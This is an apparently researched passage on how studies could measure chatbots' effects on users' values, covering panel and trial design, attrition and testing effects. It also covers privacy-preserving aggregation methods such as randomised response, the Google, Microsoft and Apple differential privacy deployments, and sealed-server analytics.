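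The correlation of 0.7 is more optimistic over long periods. When Rahman and colleagues gave 100 people three versions of their questionnaire in one sitting, scores on the versions correlated at 0.79 on average. In the Dutch panel described earlier, the correlation after a year averaged 0.53. A panel with that correlation would need roughly 3,000 people with usable answers, compared with 1,900 at 0.7. A longer questionnaire would help by reducing the noise in each score.

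A randomised trial needs fewer participants if researchers use the first score to predict the second instead of subtracting the first from the second. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two scores, this reduces the requirement from 3,800 to about 3,200 people per group. Fang and colleagues analysed their trial this way.

The two versions of a questionnaire also have to be equally demanding. The three versions in the American experiment differed by up to 0.37 points on some values, about as much as the chatbot's effect. The researchers gave the versions in different orders to different people, so the differences balanced out. If a panel gave everyone one version in 2024 and another in 2026, researchers could mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in values.

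### Who joins and who leaves

People who volunteer for a values study may differ from other chatbot users. The companionship study offered its 303 survey participants a $15 bonus, three times the basic payment, to share their chat history, and 167 accepted. The conversations of those who declined may have been more private, and possibly more important to them.

Random assignment makes a comparison between groups of volunteers fair, but the result may not apply to people who refused to take part. A chatbot company could invite a random sample of its users, then use group totals to compare those who agree with those who don't by characteristics such as age, time since sign-up and topics discussed. It could give more weight to participants from groups that rarely agree to take part. Weighting can't correct for differences the company doesn't observe, such as how easily people change their minds.

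Losing people later can cause a larger error. Suppose the 60 percent who stay in a panel become more dutiful by 0.05 standard deviations, while the 40 percent who leave become less dutiful by 0.10. The true average change is −0.01, but the panel shows +0.05. As with deleted chats, a larger sample would not correct the error.

Teng and colleagues compared the six people who missed their follow-up with the 47 who returned and found no significant difference in age, gender or first ratings. With only six people, the test could miss a large difference, and it can't show whether their later ratings would have changed in the same way as the others'. A better check is to offer a random sample of the people who drop out a larger payment for a very short final questionnaire, then compare their answers with those of the people who stayed.

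In trials, researchers should also keep tracking participants who don't follow the instructions. The OpenAI and MIT team excluded people who missed several daily tasks, wrote too little or did not stick to the voice or text mode they were assigned. If the least patient users of a dull chatbot dropped out, those who remained would be more patient than people in the other groups, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

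### How taking part changes people

Answering questions about values can make people think about them. Teresa might never have wondered how much obedience matters to her until she answered a panel question about it, and her second answer might be influenced by thinking about it occasionally over the next two years. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their repeated questionnaires may have drawn attention to values. Between the second and third dilemmas, the people who had only read the fixed text moved a further 0.11 points towards personal focus, or 0.13 standard deviations. In a group of 50, that could easily be chance, but a real effect of this size would be more than twice the change that the panel above is designed to detect.

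In a randomised trial, the effect of repeated questions largely cancels out, because both groups answer the same ones. The effect would remain only if the questions changed how people reacted to the chatbot. The Hong Kong participants, for instance, gave a new rating straight after the persuasion and may have remembered it two weeks later. Researchers could test for this by omitting the immediate rating for a random half of participants.

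Questioning a panel's members may itself change their later answers, and a panel without a comparison group has no protection against this. The usual remedy is to question new people on the second date and compare them with the panel's members, but detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group. With a panel of 1,900, no number of newcomers would be enough, because the error in the panel's own average is already too large. A panel of that size may therefore detect a small change without being able to show that its own questions didn't cause it.

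People may also write differently when they know researchers will read their chats. To make participants feel less observed, Teng and colleagues used an experimenter who did not understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, and made sure participants knew this. Researchers in the American experiment told participants that it was about advice and assessing chatbots, and revealed their interest in values only afterwards. Researchers running a European panel that needs explicit consent to study moral and political views could not hide its purpose so easily.

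Assigned conversations pose a similar problem. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day when the minimum was five, so many were probably just completing the task. If participants use their own accounts instead, researchers can also ask permission to analyse conversations from before they joined the panel. A sudden fall in family topics or emotional language on the day of joining would suggest that knowing they were being studied had changed what people wrote.

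### Finding people without AI

The OpenAI and MIT trial had no group that stayed away from chatbots. Its participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the change. Nearly half of the participants were using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week before the trial.

More than a billion people now use AI, so adults who have never used a chatbot are a shrinking and probably unusual group. If they differ from users in age, education or attitudes to technology, their values may have been changing at a different rate all along. Past use also affects how people respond to a new chatbot. In the companionship study, participants' ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of the plain chatbot.

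Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing two kinds of chatbot, such as a blunt one and an agreeable one, instead of comparing a chatbot with no chatbot. That would show whether a chatbot's design affects values, but would miss any effect the two versions share.

Researchers could also pay a random half of users to stop for several months. This would measure the effect of stopping, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting, since people might keep values they had already adopted. Many would not comply. If only half of those paid to stop did so, and everyone in the other group continued, the average difference between the groups would be half as large as with full compliance. The trial would need four times as many people, or about 15,000 per group.

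### The average person and Teresa

As with pooled logs, the precision of a panel's average does not apply to any one member. With a correlation of 0.7, the differences between people's two scores have a standard deviation of about 0.77. If the average rises by 0.05 and the differences follow a bell curve, about 53 percent of people will score higher the second time and 47 percent lower. If a company truthfully reported that its users had become more dutiful on average, readers could infer almost nothing about whether Teresa had.

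Teresa's own two answers would show a change only if it was large. The short questionnaire in the American experiment had an average reliability of about 0.76, so roughly a quarter of the variance in its scores was noise. Her score would have to move by about 1.4 standard deviations before chance became an unlikely explanation. With the full 57 questions, reliability was about 0.9, which would lower the threshold to about 0.9 standard deviations. Typical drift over two years is less than a tenth of that lower threshold.

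Some of the variation in how people's answers change over two years reflects real changes in their values. To estimate how much, researchers could give part of the panel the questionnaire twice within a few weeks, then subtract the variation in those short-term changes from the variation in the two-year changes. This would estimate gross change without identifying whose values changed.

A trial cannot show how the chatbot affected Teresa in particular either. It compares average results for people who received one chatbot with those for people who received another, and Teresa receives only one. If her score fell sharply after her father's illness, the researchers could not observe how it would have changed with the other chatbot. They could read the conversations she had agreed to share and interview her about what she thought had changed her mind, but the trial could not confirm her explanation,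 even if it was right.

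## Aggregation on the user's device or in a sealed server

In on-device aggregation, each user's device does the computing and sends out only noisy or combined results. A company could use this method to count how many users' values had changed without keeping their conversations. For example, software on Teresa's phone would score her messages for family duty in April 2024, store the score, and compare it with the score for her new messages in July 2026. It would send the company only a yes or no on whether her score had moved by more than a set amount. The software would sometimes send the wrong answer on purpose so that nobody could be sure about Teresa, but the company could correct for these errors across a million users.

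### Five running totals

Teresa's phone can measure her drift without storing her messages. To calculate the slope of a straight line through her scores, it needs only five running totals: the number of scores, the sum of their times, the sum of the squared times, the sum of the scores, and the sum of each time multiplied by its score. Suppose three conversations score 2, 3 and 5 in months 0, 1 and 2.

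| | Time | Time squared | Score | Time × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First conversation** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Second conversation** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Third conversation** | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |

With *n* scores, the slope is:

slope = (*n* × sum of time × score − sum of times × sum of scores) / (*n* × sum of squared times − (sum of times)²)

In this example, the slope is (3 × 13 − 3 × 10) / (3 × 5 − 3²) = 9/6, or 1.5 points a month. When a fourth conversation arrives, the software adds that conversation's figures to the totals and can then delete the text.

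Deletion by the user is harder to handle. If Teresa deletes the third conversation, the software has to remove its figures from every total, which lowers the slope to 1. It can do this only if it has kept that conversation's time and score; otherwise the deleted chat will still affect her result. But keeping a time and score for every chat creates a dated record of her moral views, which European law may treat as sensitive data.

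A new scoring model is also a problem, because its scores don't match the old ones and the deleted text can't be rescored. The software could start a fresh set of totals with each model and average the slopes, but slopes from shorter periods are less precise. If the model changes halfway through a two-year record, averaging the two one-year slopes doubles the error in Teresa's slope.

### Randomised response

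The deliberate errors come from a 1960s survey technique called randomised response. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) illustrates it with a question about membership in the Communist Party. The respondent secretly tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, a second toss decides whether she says yes or no. Her answer is true 75 percent of the time, and she can always say that the coin decided it.

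Software can set the proportion of true answers more precisely. Let *p* be the probability that Teresa's phone sends the true answer. If her score has moved, the phone sends a yes with probability *p*. If it has not, the phone sends a yes with probability 1 − *p*. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any output can reveal about one person. It requires the ratio of these two probabilities to be no greater than *e* to the power of epsilon, where *e* is about 2.718 and a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Setting the ratio equal to the limit gives:

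*p* / (1 − *p*) = *e*^epsilon, so *p* = *e*^epsilon / (1 + *e*^epsilon)

At an epsilon of 1, *p* is 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73. If a tenth of all users have moved, a yes from Teresa's phone then raises the probability that she is one of them from 10 percent to about 23 percent. At an epsilon of zero, *p* is 0.5 and the answers contain no information.

The company can recover the true share of movers because it knows how often phones send false answers. If *y* is the share of yeses it receives:

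true share = (*y* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

In the earlier example of net and gross change, 30 percent of users switched sides on family duty, half in each direction. Out of a million phones, about 219,000 of the 300,000 movers' phones would send a yes, and so would about 188,000 of the others. The company would receive 40.8 percent yeses. Subtracting 0.269 and dividing by 0.462 gives 30 percent. The standard error of the result is:

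standard error = √(*y* × (1 − *y*) / number of phones) / (2*p* − 1)

For a million phones, this is about 0.1 percentage points. The false answers reduce precision, since a million noisy answers contain about as much information as 186,000 true ones.

Each phone holds its owner's earlier score, so it can detect whether that score has changed. The company can therefore count the users whose scores rose or fell, whom fresh samples would miss, without linking anyone's records. To measure rises and falls separately, it could have a random half of the phones report only rises and the other half only falls, with an error of about 0.14 points for each.

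A single noisy bit from each phone can also measure the average change. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes a method that Microsoft uses for this. If changes in family duty range from −2 to +2 points, the phone sends a 1 with a probability that rises in a straight line from 0.27 at −2 to 0.73 at +2, and otherwise sends a 0. With a million phones and a similar correction, the error in the average is about 0.004 points.

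### What repeated reports give away

If Teresa's phone sends a report every month with fresh noise, the false answers gradually cancel out. A company that believed a single report would be right 73 percent of the time. If her true answer stayed the same for a year and the company went by the majority of twelve reports, it would be right about 95 percent of the time. Erlingsson and colleagues note that if someone in their coin-tossing survey answers yes 75 times out of 100, the chance that the true answer is no is less than one in a billion billion.

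Differential privacy accounts for repeated reports from the same device by adding up their epsilons. Twelve reports, each with an epsilon of 1, can have a total epsilon of 12. The limit on the ratio of probabilities then rises from 2.7 to about 163,000, which leaves hardly any protection. Engineers at Google, Microsoft and Apple have had to deal with this because they wanted fresh statistics from the same devices every day.

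### Google's stored noise

Erlingsson and colleagues designed RAPPOR to let Google collect settings from its Chrome browser, partly to find malicious software that changes people's homepages. Their solution was to generate most of the noise once and store it:

1. The browser converts the homepage address into a row of 128 ones and zeros, in which at most two positions hold a one.
2. It replaces each digit with a coin toss 75 percent of the time and keeps the real digit otherwise. It stores the result and reuses it for as long as the homepage stays the same.
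3. Each day it sends a fresh, noisier copy, in which a stored one goes out as a one 75 percent of the time and a stored zero goes out as a one 50 percent of the time.

Someone who collected a user's reports for years could work out the stored row, but that row is already noisy. With these settings, one report has an epsilon of 0.53, and an unlimited number of reports on the same homepage have a combined epsilon of about 2. Without the daily noise, the browser would send an identical row every day, and that row could be used to track the user.

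About 14 million people who had agreed to share statistics sent reports each day. The researchers detected 31 unexpected homepages among 8,616 candidate addresses. They could identify a homepage only if at least about 14,000 people had it, so the same settings would probably miss a severe change in the values of a few thousand chatbot users.

The long-term guarantee of stored noise assumes that a user's true answer does not change, which limits its use in a study of changing values. Suppose Teresa's phone reports every month on whether she has a strong sense of family duty. Erlingsson and colleagues say that very slow change in her answer weakens the guarantee only slightly, but that rapid, related changes need extra protection, such as dividing a fixed epsilon among the reports. And because the company combines each month's reports without linking them, it learns only the share of users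 who have a strong sense of duty. In the example above, that share would stay the same while 30 percent of people switched. To measure gross change, the question each phone answers has to be about whether its user has changed.

### Microsoft's rounding

Stored noise works poorly for numbers that vary a little from day to day, such as the seconds someone spends in an app, because every new number needs new noise. Ding and colleagues therefore round the numbers first, using a cutoff chosen at random for each user.

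Suppose family duty is scored from 0 to 10, and each phone rounds its owner's score to either 0 or 10. Teresa's phone happens to round up any score of 5 or more. Another phone's cut-off might be 2 or 9. Among many people with a score of 3.1, about 31 percent would have a cut-off low enough to round up to 10, so the average of their rounded scores would still be about 3.1. Each phone draws one noisy bit for 0 and one for 10 in advance, and always sends the bit that matches its owner's rounded score. Small changes in the owner's score then rarely change what the phone sends.

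If Teresa's score falls from 6 to 4, her rounded score falls from 10 to 0. At an epsilon of 1, her two stored bits differ with a probability of about 61 percent. If the bits differ, her reports switch, and anyone who can link them will know for certain that her score has changed. If rises and falls are equally common, they can also infer the direction, with odds of about seven to one of being right. Such a leak may be tolerable for a count of seconds in an app, but a change in values may be exactly what a user wants to hide.

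Microsoft reduces the leak by flipping each outgoing bit 20 percent of the time. Ding and colleagues present this as a way to hide the exact date of a change. A lasting change would still soon become visible, because over twelve reports a stored 0 would be sent as a 1 about twice, and a stored 1 about ten times.

Microsoft introduced the system in Windows 10, starting with people who test early versions, and collected data on app use every six hours. The stored bits have an epsilon of 1. Ding and colleagues put the epsilon of a single flipped report at 0.686, although their formula gives about 0.57 for these settings. They also examined 31 days of use by 3 million people. For each of two apps, more than 2 million people had a rounded score that never changed, which made them hard to tell apart. Between 1 and 5 percent had a pattern of changes that at most one other person shared. This method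 protects people with unusual histories the least, and in a study of values they might include the people who had changed most.

### Apple's daily limits

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes how the company learns which emojis, new words and troublesome websites are common among users who opt in. The device adds fresh noise to each event instead of reusing earlier noise, waits, and sends a small random sample of the noisy records. Apple relies on such limits and on anonymity to protect users, so its servers discard the IP address, the time of arrival and any sign that two records came from the same device.

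An archived version of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* lists an epsilon of 4 for emoji, with one record a day; 4 for word suggestions, with two records a day; and 2 for the types of health data people edit. It also lists 4 for one Safari feature, but another version lists 8. If Teresa's phone answered a yes-or-no question at an epsilon of 4, it would send the true answer 98 percent of the time.

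Apple did not publish these numbers at first. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out by reverse-engineering the software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). Each record had an epsilon of 1 or 2, but the settings for the four original features allowed a total epsilon of 16 a day. One feature did not yet run on Macs, which left 6 a day there, and the iPhone software they examined allowed 14. The allowance renewed every day, so the total had no lifetime limit, and any unused part carried over. 9to5Mac reported that Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called an epsilon of 14 a day "relatively pointless" as a safeguard.

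Apple argues that the epsilons add up against a user only if someone can tell which records are hers, and that it discards this information. Access Now credits Apple for this but still objects that the privacy loss, measured by epsilon, is unbounded in the long run. Both points are correct. Discarding identifiers probably protects people well in practice, but only as long as Apple keeps doing it, whereas the noise is added before the data leaves the phone.

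| | Google (Chrome) | Microsoft (Windows) | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it collects** | Homepages and other settings | Seconds spent in apps | Emojis, new words, websites |
| **Frequency** | Daily | Every six hours | One or two records a day per feature |
| **Epsilon of one report** | 0.53 | 0.69 as published | Mostly 2 to 4 |
| **Protection over time** | Stored noise | Rounding, stored noise and random flips | Daily limits and no identifiers |

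An epsilon is also hard to interpret without the period it covers. Ted, a blogger who lists real deployments, reports that Google's Environmental Insights Explorer uses an epsilon of 2 for each week of a user's data. Over a year, that could add up to an epsilon of 104.

### Twelve reports or one

A company that wants to limit Teresa's total epsilon to 1 a year has to choose between frequent reports and precise ones. If her phone reports every month, each report gets an epsilon of one-twelfth, and the phone sends the true answer only 52 percent of the time. The table shows three ways to use a million phones.

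| | True answers | Error in each figure | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every phone reports its owner's position each month** | 52% | 1.2 points | Net change |
| **A different twelfth of phones reports on change each month** | 73% | 0.4 points | Gross change, updated monthly |
| **Every phone reports on change once, at the end of the year** | 73% | 0.1 points | Gross change, once a year |

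The monthly reports are the worst choice for measuring slow drift. Even fitting a straight line to all twelve monthly figures would leave an error of about 1.2 points in the estimated net change over a year. Monthly reports would need more than 100 times as many phones to match the precision of the single yearly report.

Having a different twelfth of the phones report each month is a good compromise. Each phone compares its owner's latest score with the one from a year earlier and reports once a year, in a month the software picks at random. The company gets a new figure every month and could notice a jump after a model release, while each person's privacy loss (epsilon) is only 1 a year. After five years the total would be 5, so a long study would also need a lifetime limit on each person's epsilon.

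### Sealed servers

All of these systems need heavy noise because each device adds its own before the company sees any data. A sealed server needs much less noise. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The processor can also produce a signed statement of which software is running, which is called attestation.

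Google announced a system of this kind in March 2025. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, introduced it as a successor to Google's earlier method of analysing data on users' devices and releasing only combined results. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a later version, which works in four steps:

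1. The phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits.
2. A key service, which itself runs in a sealed server, releases the decryption key only to software on that list.
3. The approved software decrypts and analyses the data inside the sealed server.
4. The software adds noise to the combined results and releases nothing else.

Google publishes the code, so outsiders can check whether it matches the software identified in the signed statement. They still have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

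For a study of values, the main gain is precision. If Teresa joins or leaves a group, the number of movers in it changes by at most one, so at an epsilon of 1 the server needs to add noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.4 people. Randomised response on a million phones has an error of about 1,060 people. The difference matters most for small groups. Among 10,000 users in one sign-up cohort, randomised response would have an error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.014 points for the server's noise. Monthly reports also become practical, because splitting the epsilon across twelve reports raises the noise in each to only about 17 people.

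A sealed server can also run a language model that is too large for a phone. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes how Google does this for Recorder, a Pixel phone app that records and transcribes speech. One of Google's Gemma models labels the data inside the sealed server, and the company's analysts see only noisy totals. This system resembles Anthropic's Clio, but its privacy depends on sealed hardware and a mathematical limit rather than mainly on a model leaving out personal details.

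These analyses still run at a modest scale. According to slides by Tandon (2026), Google runs them on ordinary processors with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch. Models above 20 billion parameters are hard to run this way. Scoring ten conversations a month for each of a million users would take about 100 batches a month, which seems feasible, but a small model would probably misjudge people's values more often than the large models in the studies described earlier.

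To follow Teresa, the system would also need her earlier score. Her phone could store it and upload it in encrypted form with her new messages, or the server could keep her five totals encrypted between runs. The list of permitted steps would have to allow for this from the start.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across several interactions without letting staff read them, in order to catch misuse rather than study values. The scheme is for businesses that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) and do not want OpenAI to keep their data. The text stays on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related interactions together, and OpenAI receives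 only the category and severity of any alert. OpenAI's head of product policy gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's central claim until it published the white paper promised for September. The paper now seems to be out, because OpenAI's developer documentation, last updated after 24 September, refers readers to the paper's Appendix A. The documentation also lists exceptions. For example, OpenAI keeps images its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and people review them.

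Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that the scheme does not apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, so it would not cover Teresa. An API customer may also be a company with thousands of users of its own, so a pattern across its interactions may not describe one person. The scheme produces an alert about a particular customer, whereas a study of values should release only totals. Still, if the scheme works as OpenAI describes, software can compare a customer's earlier and later conversations without giving staff access to either.

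### Lost phones and second devices

On-device aggregation relies on data stored on the phone instead of an identifier. Users can lose this data as they lose cookies, for example by buying a new phone or reinstalling the app. An encrypted backup could transfer the scores to a new phone if users had turned it on.

A person with two devices causes different errors. If Teresa uses a phone and a laptop, her record is split between them, as with cookies, and she is counted twice because both send reports. Suppose half of users have one device and 10 percent of them have changed, while the other half have two devices and 20 percent of them have changed. The true share is 15 percent, but the share calculated from the reports would be 16.7 percent. Two reports also reveal more about Teresa than one, a risk that Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledge for people with several devices or accounts. They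 suggest running the collection once per account and sharing the stored noise between devices, which brings back some of the linkage the method was meant to avoid.

### Scores that nobody can check

The company can correct for the false answers that phones are programmed to send, because it knows their exact rate. But it doesn't know how often the scoring model is wrong, and nobody can check by reading the text once it has been deleted.

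These errors can be much larger than the privacy noise. Under the earlier assumptions, typical drift is 0.04 a year, and the noise in one conversation is as large as the differences between people's usual levels. Suppose the phone reports whether its owner has crossed the midpoint of the scale, and drift is unrelated to where people start. About 2.5 percent of people would actually cross over two years. The table shows how many would appear to cross.

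| Conversations scored each time | Appear to cross over two years | Appear to cross between two sets from the same period |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| **120** | 4.8% | 4.1% |

With ten conversations, most of the apparent movers are errors, even though the company can measure the 13.9 percent to within about 0.1 points.

The last column suggests a remedy. The software could score two separate sets of conversations from the same period, when real drift is negligible, and report whether they fall on different sides of the midpoint. The company could then compare how often this happens with the two-year rate. With 120 conversations in each set, the gap of 0.7 points would be clear if a million phones reported a result for each comparison. With ten conversations in each set, the gap is only 0.2 points, too small to distinguish reliably from the noise of randomised response. A sealed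 server could detect the smaller gap with the same number of people.

This check catches only errors that vary from one conversation to the next. If the model treats silence as indifference and people gradually stop discussing their parents, both sets from 2026 will be wrong in the same direction. Attestation can prove that the approved model ran, but not that it scored Teresa correctly. To detect such errors, the company would need to run the same software on the phones of some users who let researchers read their conversations, such as members of a consented panel. Researchers could then compare the software's scores with their own reading and with the panel's questionnaires.

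Software updates make the problem worse because outsiders have to inspect each new version. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists updates, incidents and appeals among the difficulties of sealed systems.

### Fixed questions

Someone has to choose which values to measure before users write their messages. If a user's phone scored only family duty from 2024 to 2026, an analyst who decided in 2026 to study loyalty to friends would have no earlier scores for it.

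Some systems let analysts find items they did not list in advance. Google could search old RAPPOR reports for a homepage that nobody had thought of when the browsers sent them, because the reports encoded the whole address. Tandon describes a step that discovers labels in the data, with an epsilon of 1 for each user, so analysts don't have to supply a complete list. Neither method would recover an opinion that the software had never recorded.

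The company also has to choose the smallest change that counts. If phones report only changes of more than one point, the study will miss a half-point change in every user. Reporting the average change would reveal that shift, but changes in opposite directions would cancel out, so a study would need both measures and would have to divide the epsilon between them.

### Consent, and a provider that already has the text

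Teresa might not want software to rate her morals even if nobody sees the rating. The systems in Chrome and on Apple's devices collect data only from people who agree to share statistics, and most people would probably find a score for family duty more intrusive than a count of emojis. If the people who refuse differ from those who agree, the results will be biased, as in any volunteer sample.

Scores stored on a device can also leak to people nearby. Tang and colleagues found that anyone with administrator access to a Mac could open the database of noisy records and might be able to test whether its owner had ever typed an unusual word. If Teresa's phone held 27 months of her family duty scores, her brother might want to read them. Encryption would reduce that risk, and storing five totals would expose less than storing every score.

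The privacy gain is also smaller for a chatbot than for a keyboard. Apple can learn which emojis are popular without receiving what people type. Teresa's chatbot provider has to process her messages to answer them, so it already has the text when her phone sends its noisy yes. The noise protects her from people who see only the reports, and the totals let the provider delete her conversations sooner. But if the provider keeps the conversations, on-device aggregation hides almost nothing from it. A provider could compute the same five totals for each account on its own servers, which would be simpler and would cover all of a user's devices.

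A provider could close this gap by running the chatbot itself inside sealed servers. Google describes such a design for its Private AI Compute, in which only approved software runs on the machines that process users' data and administrators cannot access those machines. If Teresa's chatbot worked this way, the provider would see neither her messages nor her scores, and would learn about her values only through noisy totals.

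### No measurement of values so far

None of the deployments described here has measured a change in anyone's values. Chrome reported homepages, Windows reported time spent in apps, and Apple's devices reported data such as emojis and websites. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* mentions drift, but there the word refers to a model getting worse at its job, for example because people in one region have started using new slang. Google's analysis of Recorder uses the closest technique, in that a language model interprets what people say and only noisy totals are released, but it studies how people use the app. To measure changes in values, a system would also have to store each person's earlier score and report the change.
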